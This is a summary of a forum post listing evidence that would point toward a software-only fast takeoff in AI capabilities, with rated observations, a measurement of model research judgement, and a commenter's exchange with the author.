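A forum post from January 2026, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, lists what would make its author expect software progress alone to lead rapidly to superhuman AI. The table gives the main items and the post's rating of each one's strength.

| Observation | Strength |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after the supply of chips nears its limits | Strong |
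| A randomised trial, or another study that separates labour from compute, finds compounding gains from labour | Strong |
| Universities or Chinese laboratories with few chips keep making large contributions to algorithms | Strong |
| Techniques found in small experiments also work at large scale | Strong |
| Laboratories with talented staff keep up with rivals that have more compute | Medium |
| AI coding tools bring large gains in productivity | Weaker |
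| Algorithmic progress hardly slows, and major new designs keep arriving at a constant rate | Relatively weak |
| Mathematical or conceptual work proves particularly useful | Weak |

Most of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 concern coding and productivity. The post treats these as a weaker signal because once AI writes all the code, progress will probably depend on judgement about which research to pursue. In one early measurement of that judgement, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour and asked its models what to do next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't mean that the models have better judgement overall.

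The post's author expects reasonably decisive evidence by 2030. A commenter doubts that anything observed before then would help much. The commenter thinks a software explosion would depend on some mental ability that AI can increase but people barely can, such as forming good theories from very few experiments. If so, data on human researchers would reveal little about it, and each AI system that failed to start an explosion would show only that this system was not capable enough. The author replies that early AI researchers will probably work much like a large human workforce, so low returns today would still make an explosion less likely.
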